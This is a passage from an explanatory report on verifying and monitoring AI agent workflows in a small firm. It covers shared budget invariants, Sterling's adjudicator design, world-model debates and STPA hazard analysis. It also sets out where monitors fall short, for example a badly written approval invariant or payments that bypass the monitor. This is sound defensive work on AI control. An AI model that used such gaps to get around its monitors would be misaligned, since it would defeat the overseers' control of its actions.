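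The smart-home apps are the closest match to the firm's workflows. Both are small, have separate purposes and act on the same equipment, and the rules that matter most concern the whole system. But each app is a fixed program, so *Soteria* can extract everything it might do from its code. A language model has no such code, so an equally strong check would have to account for any action the agent's tools and monitors permit. That check would produce more warnings, and probably more false ones.

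The protocol attacks are relevant to an agent's workflows because an agent often uses the same credentials for several jobs. But they assume an attacker who can intercept, replay and redirect every message, which is much more control than someone has by sending the firm a misleading invoice or email. The comparison is fair when the workflows exchange messages through places outsiders can write to, such as a shared mailbox, but too pessimistic when they communicate only through a database the firm controls.

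The Wi-Fi flaw is a good model of what can go wrong when one workflow hands something to another, such as a key, a reservation or an approved order. The second workflow may depend on facts about that item that the first workflow's proof doesn't cover. Public scrutiny doesn't reliably find such gaps. This one went unnoticed even though the standard was in use on a vast number of devices and the two proofs had been available for years.

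IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each resemble a single verified workflow more than a group of them. Their bugs still matter to the firm for two reasons. Every monitor depends on interface code, a specification and a verifier, and most of the bugs occurred without an attacker, when a server crashed at a bad moment, a packet arrived twice or one computer fell behind.

None of the counts is a failure rate for verified systems in general, because in each case researchers were looking for failures, and researchers rarely write papers about combinations that work.

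In nearly all these cases, the verified part behaved as proved. The closest to an exception is a crash in Verdi. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind asked another server for the missing entries, the second server ran out of memory while building the list. The function responsible was part of the verified code and would have produced the correct list, but the proof assumed unlimited memory. The crash could have spread from server to server until the whole service was down.

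## Does covering the interactions require the large model that small ones avoid?

The firm's first model of Refunds held a single number. To cover how its workflows affect each other, the firm has since had to record a shared budget with reservations, suppliers' account numbers, who edited those numbers, and where each file may go. If every interaction adds something to a common model, the firm may end up with the large model it was trying to avoid.

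One view is that the common model can stay small because it needs only the system-wide rules and the variables that workflows share. The opposing view is that workflows also affect each other through customers, staff and markets, and that predicting the variables that matter for safety is as hard as predicting the world.

### The dispute over world models

Both views appear in an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' design, in which a verifier checks an AI system against a mathematical model of its surroundings. One critic thought that the plan needed a model that predicts the world as well as the AI does, and that this was very likely to be "totally unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labor". Skalse, who co-wrote the design, replied that the model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce.

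The critic doubted that this makes the job easier, because anything in the world can affect those variables indirectly. A program that predicts only scientific papers, and only in lower case, is about as hard to build as one that predicts text in general. Making the model cautious doesn't help much either, because a cautious verifier that can't tell code with an undiscovered security flaw from safe code will never let the AI run any code.

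Skalse pointed to existing proofs that don't require modelling most of the world. Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The critic accepted that such checks improve safety but asked whether a world model would allow any checks that conventional tools don't. Skalse suggested that a detailed model of the human body could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Nobody has such a model yet, so the two didn't settle the question.

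*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the design, adds that a model can be vague without being wrong. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 is enough to prove any rule that holds at every temperature below 50. The firm's proof about its shared budget uses a similarly vague model, in which customers may request any refund at any time, so the firm doesn't have to predict their requests.

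### Rules about actions and rules about outcomes

Suppose a late refund angers a customer, the customer complains publicly, and the complaint worries a supplier, who then demands payment in advance. Purchasing now wants to pay 50 today. None of the firm's models contains this chain of events, but the daily limit still holds, because the chain can affect the day's total only through a payment by the agent, and the payment tool checks the budget first. The critic's argument therefore doesn't apply to rules about what the agent itself does, as long as the firm can check every such action.

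The concern does apply when a rule is about what happens after an action. Suppose the firm has 120 in the bank on Monday, owes wages of 70 on Friday and must never be overdrawn. Customers usually pay it about 200 during the week. To prove that it will keep the rule without predicting customers' payments, the firm has to assume that none of them pays, so it can spend only 50 before Friday. This is safe, but it may stop the firm from buying stock it could easily afford. A forecast of customers' payments would let it spend more, but then the proof would depend on the forecast being accurate.

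*In response to critiques* suggests a monitor that compares outcomes with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious policy when they differ. This works only if the switch comes early enough. If the firm relied on the forecast and spent 100 by Wednesday, and no customer has paid, the remaining 20 won't cover the wages however cautious the firm becomes.

| Rule | What the firm has to model |
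|---|---|
| Pay out at most 100 a day | Payments and the budget |
| Pay only accounts that suppliers have confirmed | Account numbers and a record of confirmations |
| Never be overdrawn | The bank balance and the worst that others might do to it |
| Never drive a supplier out of business | Suppliers' finances and much of their market |

The first two rules support a small common model, and the last supports the critic. Relatedly, Doshi and colleagues favour agents with narrow tasks because people find it hard to say precisely what an agent with a wide scope must not do.

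### Lamport's case against splitting proofs

Even for rules that need only a small model, the firm has to decide whether to split the proof by workflow. Lamport argued in 1997 that splitting usually adds work. At best, it leaves the same steps to prove, and someone also has to write each part's assumptions about the others and check that the parts fit together.

Lamport's alternative is to start from the whole system. In a note on the paper, Lamport uses the example of mutual exclusion, which guarantees that two programs never use something at the same time. Designers find an invariant for the whole system and show that every program's actions preserve it, rather than designing the programs separately and hoping that the guarantee will follow. The shared budget works the same way, so Lamport's objection is compatible with a small common model. It counts against proving the workflows first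 and looking for the system-wide rule afterwards.

Lamport also gave a rough law that a proof's length grows with the length of the system's description multiplied by the length of its invariant. Because the invariant grows with the description, proof length grows with the square of the description's length. Lamport expected the proof for a 1,900-line description of a protocol for a new computer to be about 1,500 times as long as the proof for a 50-line description of an algorithm.

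Lamport allowed two exceptions. Splitting is worthwhile if the parts become small enough for a computer to check automatically, and it is unavoidable when people want to use one component in several systems. The firm's workflows fit both exceptions, since their models are tiny and the firm may buy some of the workflows from suppliers. But AI tools make a single large proof more practical, so readability is the stronger reason to keep the parts separate.

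### One adjudicator for the shared rules

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, presents Agentic Redux, a design that keeps agents narrow but checks shared rules centrally. Each agent can read only part of the system's state and can't change any of it. It sends proposed changes to an adjudicator, an ordinary program that can read the whole state. For each proposal, the adjudicator computes the state that would result, tests it against a list of invariants, and commits the change only if they all hold. Otherwise it rejects the proposal or refers it to a person. It logs every decision.

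Sterling built the design for billing rules at Arizona's AHCCCS health programme. In one example, the programme covers up to three detailed drug tests in 90 days for patients who have gone at least 90 days without a positive result, but only one every seven days for those with a recent positive. A patient passes a detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March, a quick screening detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test. A billing agent that still has the old record counts this as the second of three and treats it as covered. But the positive screening means the seven-day limit now applies, and only three days have passed, so the programme won't pay. The adjudicator can detect this because it has access to the clinical record as well as the bills.

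The main theorem covers any domain D, meaning a set of state variables, possible actions and invariants. Let s₀ be the starting state, e₀ a program that follows the architecture's rules, and ω the sequence of all replies from language models and tools. Then:

if s₀ satisfies the invariants of D, so does every state reachable from s₀ by running e₀ with ω.

This holds for every ω, so it covers mistaken and malicious replies too. The proof is the usual induction for an invariant, since only the adjudicator can change the state and it never commits a state that fails a test. The result holds even if the code that computes the new state has bugs, because the adjudicator tests that state before committing it.

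### Finding roles and invariants from footprints

In Sterling's method, an expert first describes the domain: the things in it, the processes they go through and the policies that apply. A language model then derives the agents' roles:

1. List everything each process reads or writes, which is its footprint.
2. Group processes whose footprints overlap substantially.
3. Give each group a role that can see the combined footprint of its processes.
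4. Check that no role sees anything its processes don't need, and split the role if it does.

In its formal version, the last check rules out no roles, because a role's footprint is defined as the combined footprint of its processes. Even a role that performs every process in the firm passes, so someone still has to judge whether a role is too broad.

Invariants come from policies and from the conditions that must hold before a process can start, and each policy or condition supplies at least one. The expert can check the list by following something the system handles, such as a patient or an order, from start to finish and asking at each step whether the invariants block every change that should be impossible.

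For software vulnerability disclosure, one of Sterling's domains, the method produced nine invariants for four agents. One limits how many reports a maintainer receives within a set period. This is some evidence that a common model can stay small in a realistic job. Five of the nine depend on outside facts, such as whether a maintainer has released a fix. The system records these facts instead of predicting them, which keeps the model small, but a false record can make the adjudicator allow something it shouldn't.

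### The limits of the adjudicator

The adjudicator enforces a badly written invariant exactly as written. Suppose the firm requires a manager's approval for each supplier payment, but the approval field changes to "yes" when the manager opens the request. The theorem still holds, and the agent can pay a supplier when the manager has opened the request but not approved it.

Sterling divides invariants into local ones, which an agent can enforce itself, and cross-cutting ones, which the adjudicator must enforce. The formal definition calls an invariant cross-cutting only if it doesn't fit inside any single role's slice. So b ≥ 0 is local to Refunds, because Refunds can see b. But Purchasing also spends from b, so leaving the rule to Refunds would let the agent overspend. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the adjudicator tests every invariant on every proposal. The firm should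 make sure the adjudicator in its system does so.

All changes also have to pass through a single adjudicator. Sterling argues that this adds little delay because the agents do the slow work and the adjudicator only runs quick tests. The delays are worse when the adjudicator refers a decision to a person. The proof assumes that all activity stops until the person answers, so that they decide on current information. If a manager takes an hour over a supplier's bill, no customer gets a refund during that hour. MasuGate avoids much of this waiting by holding up only operations that affect each other.

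The person may also approve a change that breaks an invariant, in which case the theorem no longer applies. If a manager lets the day's total reach 110, the adjudicator would reject even a correction to a customer's address, because the new state would still have a total of 110. Sterling leaves repairing such a state to the software around the adjudicator. The theorem also doesn't cover whether work ever finishes.

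### What the checks cost

Suppose, as before, that every workflow has 10 conditions in its proof and 5 writes to shared state. If all the conditions that involve shared state are among 8 shared invariants, the firm can check each write against only those 8, or 40 checks per workflow, instead of making the pairwise checks of the Owicki-Gries method. The counts for both methods leave out the proofs of the individual workflows.

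| Workflows | Pairwise checks | Checks against 8 shared invariants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 120 |
| 4 | 600 | 160 |
| 20 | 19,000 | 800 |
| 40 | 78,000 | 1,600 |

Many of the 800 checks are trivial, because a write can't break an invariant that doesn't mention anything the write changes. If each write affects only two of the eight invariants, 200 checks are nontrivial.

The saving depends on the list staying complete and short. If two conditions in each workflow's proof depend on shared state but aren't on the list, the firm also needs 3,800 pairwise checks for them. If the number of shared invariants grows with the number of workflows, so that 40 workflows need 16, the count rises to 3,200. Doubling the number of workflows then quadruples the work, as Lamport's law predicts. Whether the common model stays small therefore depends largely on whether new workflows can reuse existing rules.

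With an adjudicator, the firm could skip the 800 proofs and test the 8 invariants each time an agent proposes a change. For 200 proposals a day, that means 1,600 simple tests, which take a computer almost no time. But the firm would discover a conflict only when the adjudicator rejected a change the firm needed.

### Looking for rules that nobody has written

None of these counts includes rules the firm has forgotten. To look for them, it can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, a method from safety engineering. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how STPA treats a system as controllers that act on processes and receive feedback. Here the agent is a controller, a payment is one of its actions, and the bank balance is feedback. The analysis works backwards from what people want to avoid. For a firm that pays wages on Fridays, it might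 go as follows:

- **Loss:** employees receive their wages late.
- **Hazard:** the budget on a Friday is smaller than the wage bill.
- **Unsafe action:** the agent pays a supplier before setting the wages aside.
- **Constraint:** the agent must set the wages aside before making any other payment on a Friday.

A hazard is a state that leads to a loss under worst-case external conditions, and people can write most constraints by negating a hazard. They can also write constraints for what to do if prevention fails, such as "if the day's total passes 100, stop all payments and call a manager". The proofs in earlier sections don't supply these instructions, because they show only that the hazardous state is unreachable in the model.

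Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents' tools by starting with everyone the agent affects, including people who don't use it. They ask what each person values and count a violation of any of those values as a loss. In their calendar example, the user values privacy, and the people at a meeting value prompt notice of changes. The developers decide which losses matter enough to prevent and write precise rules about tool calls and data to prevent them. A monitor enforces the rules.

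They sort the rules into four kinds: things the agent must never do, things it must do, things it may do without asking, and things a user must confirm. The rules can conflict. One of their cautious options bans all emails after the agent has listed the user's events, so that no private details can leak. Another rule requires an email to every attendee immediately after the agent moves a meeting. An agent that lists the events to find a clash can't then move a meeting without breaking one of these rules. The firm therefore has to check new rules against each other as well as against the workflows.

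STPA can't show that the list of hazards is complete. If a language model does the analysis, anything it overlooks may become a gap in the rules. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to the AI-assisted analysis tool itself. It derives 21 principles for what the tool writes and 8 for the system around it, each tied to the point in the code that enforces it. This makes the tool easier to audit, but people who know the business still have to look for missing hazards.

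### Admitting a payroll workflow

Suppose the firm adds a fourth workflow, Payroll, which pays wages of 70 every Friday. As before, b is unreserved money, p and q are the amounts reserved for Purchasing and Refunds, and s is the amount paid out today. Let w be the amount reserved for wages.

Payroll's footprint is everything it reads or changes. It reads the staff list, hours worked and employees' account numbers. It writes payslips and moves money from b to w, then from w to s when it pays. It also takes payment numbers from the counter that helps the bank recognize repeated requests.

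Purchasing, Refunds and the midnight reset overlap because they all change the budget. Purchasing and Refunds also use the payment counter, so every workflow that uses it needs to draw numbers in one indivisible step. A less obvious overlap involves Reporting, which corrects suppliers' bank details. If employees' bank details are in the same table, Reporting can also change where wages go.

Under its contract, Payroll relies on the other workflows to leave w and employees' account numbers unchanged and to preserve the shared invariant. Payroll guarantees that it will leave p, q and all account numbers unchanged and preserve the invariant too. The other workflows' existing guarantees don't cover w, so the firm has to add it. Purchasing and Refunds never change w, so they already meet the stronger guarantee. Reporting meets it only if the firm limits its access to suppliers' records.

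**The firm checks the shared invariants.** The budget invariant becomes s + b + p + q + w = 100, where w is the wages Payroll holds and none of the five numbers is negative. Every step in Purchasing and Refunds preserves this total, because it moves money among the first four and leaves w unchanged. The midnight reset breaks the invariant because it allows for money that Purchasing and Refunds hold overnight but not for wages that Payroll still holds, such as a salary that bounced on Friday. It should set b to 100 − p − q − w. If the firm relied on an adjudicator without an advance proof, it would discover the error when the adjudicator rejected the reset and left the agent with Friday's remaining budget on Saturday.

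The corrected invariant protects the daily limit but doesn't ensure that employees get paid. If Purchasing has reserved 50 overnight for an order awaiting approval, only 50 is available on Friday morning, which is 20 less than the wage bill. The firm could cap the other workflows' total reservations on Thursday nights at 30, or it could exclude wages from the daily limit and pay them from a separate account. The choice depends on why the firm set the limit, which no proof can determine.

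The firm should confirm complete mediation, meaning that every payment passes through the monitor. If an outside payroll company has its own access to the firm's bank, its payments never reach the monitor and s will be too low. The firm has to route those payments through its own payment tool or remove the company's access. It should also repeat the closure check on the agent's combined permissions, in case the agent can now both add employees and pay them.

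The firm has to prove the new reset correct, verify Payroll against its contract and confirm that Reporting can't edit employees' records. If wages have their own account, the internal proofs of Purchasing and Refunds remain valid. If the firm limits Thursday's reservations, it has to change Purchasing and Refunds to respect the limit and verify both again.
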